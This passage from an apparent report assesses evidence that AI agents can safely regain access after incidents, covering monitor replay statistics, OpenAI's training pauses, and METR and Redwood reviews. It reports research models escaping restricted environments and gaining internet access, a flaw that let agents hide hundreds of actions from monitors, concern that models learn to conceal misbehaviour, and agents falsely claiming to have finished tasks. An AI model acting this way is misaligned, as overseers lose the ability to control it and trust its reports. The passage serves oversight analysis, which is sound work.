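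| Has restored access gone well? | No serious circumvention of safeguards in several weeks | The number of sessions, and what would count as serious |
| Has anyone outside checked? | Nothing | Any independent assessment of the restoration |

A small replay set can't rule out a high rate of serious misses. If OpenAI had run 20 independent replays without a serious miss, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 replays without a serious miss. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, and a replay in which nothing goes wrong doesn't test whether the monitor can catch a problem.

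OpenAI's severity ratings are also debatable. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. An assessor who graded actions by their potential harm might have rated it more severe.

Good results on the incident-based tests are weaker evidence once the developer has used those tests to improve the model. Safe behaviour in later use is better evidence. OpenAI reports seeing this but gives no numbers, so nobody can compute a bound.

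A fall in reported incidents is also hard to interpret. In its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. It says that tests before deployment can't settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

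### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI paused work again later in 2026. In August, it assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. According to company evidence quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments, and some had succeeded through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not establish how often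 a determined agent would find a difficult route.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses when they reviewed part of OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. If agents could still hide actions this way after OpenAI restored access to the long-running model, the absence of observed incidents is less reassuring.

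METR also discloses limits on its independence. It assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR advises the public not to treat the assessment as formal oversight. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a later evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 2026, and a second risk-assessment exercise that ran from August to October.

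Sediqin and colleagues come closer to an independent before-and-after test. They compared two pairs of model versions on 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, using public results:

| Model | Recorded passes | Passes that met all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 27 |

Both newer versions also made fewer false claims to have finished a task. Only the drop in false claims between the GPT versions was large enough for the confidence intervals not to overlap. The researchers didn't control the harnesses, so part of the improvement could have come from the harnesses. On the professional tasks, Opus 5.5 gave less stable results than Opus 5, so an operator can't assume that an update that makes an agent steadier at one type of work will make it steadier at another.
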